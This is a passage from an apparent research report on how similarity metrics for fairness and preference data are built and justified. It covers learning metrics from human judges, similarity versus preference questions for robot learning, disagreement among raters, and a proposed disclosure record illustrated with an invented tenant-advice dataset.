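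Fleisher's second objection is that nobody can build the metric without first deciding which differences may fairly count. In one example, a college's system learns from past decisions to favour white applicants. In another, a college adds points to black applicants' test scores because they typically have less access to test preparation. Both systems can satisfy the condition, each under its own metric. The second college's metric would place a white applicant with a score of 1400 near a black applicant with 1250. Most people would see a moral difference between the two colleges, but they can't derive it from the idea of similarity, and a metric can only reflect the judgement they have already made.

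Another objection is that some values may have no common scale. Suppose someone can't choose between a drive that gives a cyclist more room and one that is smoother for the passenger. If the two were exactly equal in value, making the second slightly smoother would settle the choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that no single number represents how the person values each drive. Fleisher concludes that similarity metrics are impossible for some tasks, though he would keep individual fairness as one tool among several. A developer who accepts this argument could leave such pairs unlabelled.

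### Learning the metric from judges

A developer can try to learn the metric from people instead of writing it down. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes asking a "human fairness arbiter", who judges how similar people are without having to explain why. The arbiter answers easy questions, such as whether Ann is more like Bob or Carol, and hard ones, such as how far apart Ann and Bob are on a scale from 0 to 1.

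The method needs few hard questions. It picks one person as a representative, uses easy questions to sort everyone else by distance from that person, and asks for numerical ratings at only a few points in the sorted list. For 1,000 people, sorting takes about 10,000 easy questions, while rating every pair would take 499,500 hard ones. The estimated distance between two people is the difference between their distances from the representative.

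Apart from rounding, this estimate never exceeds the true distance, so it can only make the fairness rule stricter. However, it can reverse the order of two distances, as Ilvento acknowledges, and preference labels depend on that order. Suppose a reference is 0.2 from output B and 0.4 from output C. If the representative is 0.5 from the reference, 0.3 from B and 0.5 from C, the estimates are 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so C appears closer and the label flips. Using the reference itself as the representative avoids the problem, but then the arbiter has to sort the candidates again for every reference.

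Ilvento requires the arbiter to know the field, answer honestly, have no explicit biases, stay consistent and not change opinion during the questioning. The main results also assume that multiple arbiters fully agree, although a relaxed version allows imprecise numbers and comparisons too close to call. When arbiters differ slightly, Ilvento suggests using the smaller distance. If one arbiter puts two applicants 0.1 apart and another puts them 0.3 apart, the system must treat them as 0.1 apart, which satisfies both arbiters. Preference labels have no such cautious option, because preferring A is no stricter than preferring B.

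Shah asked ten human annotators whether a risk assessment system should treat pairs of defendants similarly, using 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Agreement was moderate, with multi-rater kappas of 0.549 and 0.512. Shah used the majority answers to fit a metric for each population, counting ties as "not similar".

Thirty black and thirty white respondents then judged how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. The median limits were 0.039 for the black panel and 0.063 for the white panel. A second way of summarising the answers gave a similar difference, but its margin of error included zero, so Shah does not treat the difference as established. Each panel judged defendants of its own group, so even a clear difference could have come from the pairs of defendants rather than the respondents. Even so, tightening the limits from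 0.10 to the two medians cut the trained system's violations from 22.1% to 3.4% of the sampled similar pairs, while its accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%.

### Which two are alike, or which is better?

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, ask about similarity in order to learn what matters to people about a robot's behaviour. A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. An encoder $\phi$ then learns to place those two close together and the third farther away. For an anchor $A$, a similar movement $P$ and a dissimilar one $N$, the loss is

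$$L(A,P,N) = \max\big(\lVert\phi(A)-\phi(P)\rVert^2 - \lVert\phi(A)-\phi(N)\rVert^2 + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the margin by which the dissimilar movement should be farther away. Since the person didn't name an anchor, each of the two similar movements takes that role once, and the losses are added. With a margin of 1, suppose the similar pair has a squared distance of 0.5, and the third movement is at 1.2 from one of them and 2.0 from the other. The losses are 0.3 and 0, so training still pushes the third movement away from the first.

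With simulated people, a representation trained on 1,000 similarity answers predicted new preferences better than one trained on 1,000 preference answers. With only 100 answers, training on similarity had no advantage on the simulated robot arm. An untrained random encoder often did better than one trained on preferences, perhaps because the trained encoder had learned accidental patterns in the preference data.

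Bobu and colleagues asked ten people 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions each. An encoder trained on the pooled similarity answers was about twice as good as a random one at recovering two features, the arm's height above the table and its distance from a laptop. It also predicted preferences better, even for a person whose similarity answers had been left out. The gains were much smaller than in simulation. The researchers had told participants about both features beforehand, so the study doesn't show that similarity questions can uncover a feature nobody has named.

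*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) later used SIRL and tested which method would rank a person's preferred alternative goal as most similar to the original. SIRL did so 12 times, compared with 9 each for cosine similarity and a language model. SIRL had the advantage of training on data about the user's own judgments, while the other two relied on general training.

Similarity questions and preference questions collect different information. Suppose one person wants the robot to carry a mug near the laptop and another wants it far away. Both may say that two movements close to the laptop are alike, but they will disagree about which movements are better. Developers can therefore pool similarity answers from people who want opposite things and reuse them for new tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists similarity questions among the kinds of feedback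 that teach a representation and not a reward. Someone still has to supply a reference to turn the answers into preference labels. When Tian and colleagues retrained their robot's encoder, they instead asked people to rank behaviours by quality, which made their metric specific to one preference.

Similarity questions still involve value judgments. Some participants in Bobu and colleagues' study struggled when movements differed in both height and distance from the laptop, because they had to decide which difference mattered more.

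Asking only which output is better can require far more answers from each person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) assumes that each person has a hidden ideal output $u$ and prefers whichever candidate is closer to it. Everyone shares the same metric, which gives a weight to each coordinate of an embedding and to each pair of coordinates, or 295,296 weights for an embedding of 768 numbers. *One for All* (2022) shows that sharing the metric across people makes the number of answers needed from each person grow roughly in proportion to the embedding's length instead of its square.

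Wang and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed from each person can't go much lower in general. If nobody answers more than 768 questions, the answers reveal nothing about the metric, even with infinitely many people who say exactly how much they prefer one output. This is because each person has an unknown ideal output with 768 coordinates, which is enough to explain all of that person's answers under any metric. The result holds for almost all sets of outputs, but if the outputs fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions, a few answers per person can be enough.

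When people judge which of two outputs is closer to a reference, the ideal is known. This may help explain why Blair and colleagues could learn a useful projection for political opinions from few triplets, since each participant's own text served as the ideal.

The wording of the question can change the learned metric. Jeon and Dragan (2018), in *Configuration Space Metrics*, showed 23 people a robot arm with three joints and asked which of four final positions looked most natural, most similar to the start, closest to the start, or most predictable. When the arm had to pull its hand in, all four questions led to nearly the same metric, which heavily penalised moving the elbow. When the arm had to reach out, the metric learned from the naturalness question penalised moving the wrist least, while those learned from the similarity and closeness questions penalised moving the shoulder least.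 But for reaching out, straight-line distance fitted people's answers almost as well as the learned metrics. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites an older finding that distances can match human similarity judgments very well if their weights change with the context. Developers may therefore need to ask again when the context changes.

### When judges disagree

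People also differ in how they use rating scales, which is why *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares language models with human answers to word triplets instead of numerical scores. At least 17 people judged each of the 2,555 triplets. The study used the majority answer and dropped 16 ties. This is simple, but a vote of 9 to 8 counts the same as a vote of 17 to 0. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) instead passes on people's uncertainty about which of three images is the odd one out. A preference dataset could likewise store the votes, so that training can give less weight to close votes.

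Another option is to satisfy every group's standard at once. Fairness limits allow this, but it can require larger changes to the scores. In an example from Shah, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and the last two as well, while another requires the same of the middle two. A system can meet either standard by moving no score by more than 1/12, but to meet both it has to move some scores by 1/4, three times as much. With $n$ people, meeting both standards can require moving scores up to $n-1$ times as far as meeting the more demanding one alone. Preference labels don't allow this kind of compromise when two groups want opposite outputs to win the same pair.

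### Who checks the judges?

If a developer validates a metric against 50 raters, a critic can ask why those 50 were chosen. If the developer answers that they were qualified, the critic can ask who chose the qualifications, because each answer depends on another choice that somebody made. Ilvento leaves the selection of arbiters open as a philosophical, political and social question, and asks, for example, whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them.

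Adding more judges doesn't stop this regress. If 100 judges each overestimate a distance by 0.2 and make independent random errors of about 0.3, averaging reduces the random error to about 0.03 but leaves the 0.2 overestimate. Fleisher makes this point about implicit bias, which many people can share without knowing it. He recommends also comparing outcomes across groups, which can reveal a bias that the judges passed on to the metric.

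One reply is that no judgment has to be beyond question. Philosophers test their judgments about particular cases against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure. Fleisher notes that Goodman, the critic of similarity, first described this method, which John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. A developer might drop a rule that favours smooth driving after seeing which drives it rewards, or dismiss a rater's judgment that contradicts a well-supported rule. This is a reasonable way to improve a metric, but it doesn't ensure that anyone other than passengers takes part in the revision.

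Dwork and colleagues' demand that the metric be public helps because it lets people outside the group object. Ilvento adds that having a separate metric for each arbiter lets the group replace an arbiter without starting again. Objections are also easier to settle when they concern a particular case. Ilvento hopes that people will agree more readily about specific cases than hypothetical ones, and Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. For preference data, that evidence could be a single pair of drives in which the metric ranks the one that passes too close to a cyclist above the other.

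The regress of who chooses the judges matters less where nearly any judges would agree, as with a robot that drops a cube, and developers can reasonably set the metric themselves. Where values differ, the people the system will affect should have a say, through a regulator in the case of traffic or directly as participants in the case of a political debate. None of these groups is neutral, but outsiders can challenge a regulator's published metric more easily than one a developer chose privately.

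### A record for distance-built datasets

People can challenge the choice of metric only if they know about it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet explaining its motivation, contents, collection process and suitable uses. This report proposes the record below as a supplement to such datasheets, using an invented dataset of 20,000 preference pairs for a chatbot that advises tenants as the example.

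| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| References and their authors | 5,000 answers that 12 advisers at one advice office wrote in 2024 and 2025 |
| Encoder and version | General English sentence encoder, version 2.1, without further training |
| Distance and weights | 0.8 × (1 − cosine similarity) + 0.2 × share of the reference's dates and sums of money that are wrong or missing |
| Aggregation | If two advisers answered the same question, the smaller distance counts |
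| Rejected alternatives | chrF, because it penalised plain wording; cosine alone, because it missed wrong deadlines |
| Flip rate | 14% of labels flip under chrF, and 38% where the two outputs give different deadlines |
| Human check | Majority of three advisers and two tenants, chosen by the office manager, agreed with 81% of labels on 385 random pairs |
| Known blind spots | Not tested on dialect or on tone; references predate a change in eviction law |

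The record is less than a page long, but it would let a second advice office see that some of the references are out of date. A tenants' group could object that advisers outnumber tenants among the judges, or ask for the 38% figure to be investigated first.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 already disclose parts of such a record. *DP²O-SR* reports the weights and the rejected alternatives, Chang and colleagues name the models that wrote their references, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports something close to a flip rate, a count of how often two rewards picked the same pair of texts. Tian and Goel would still need to add the units of their driving features and a human check. Shah quotes the judges' instructions and reports how far the judges agreed, but the accompanying materials omit their individual responses, so outsiders can't test a different rule for combining them.
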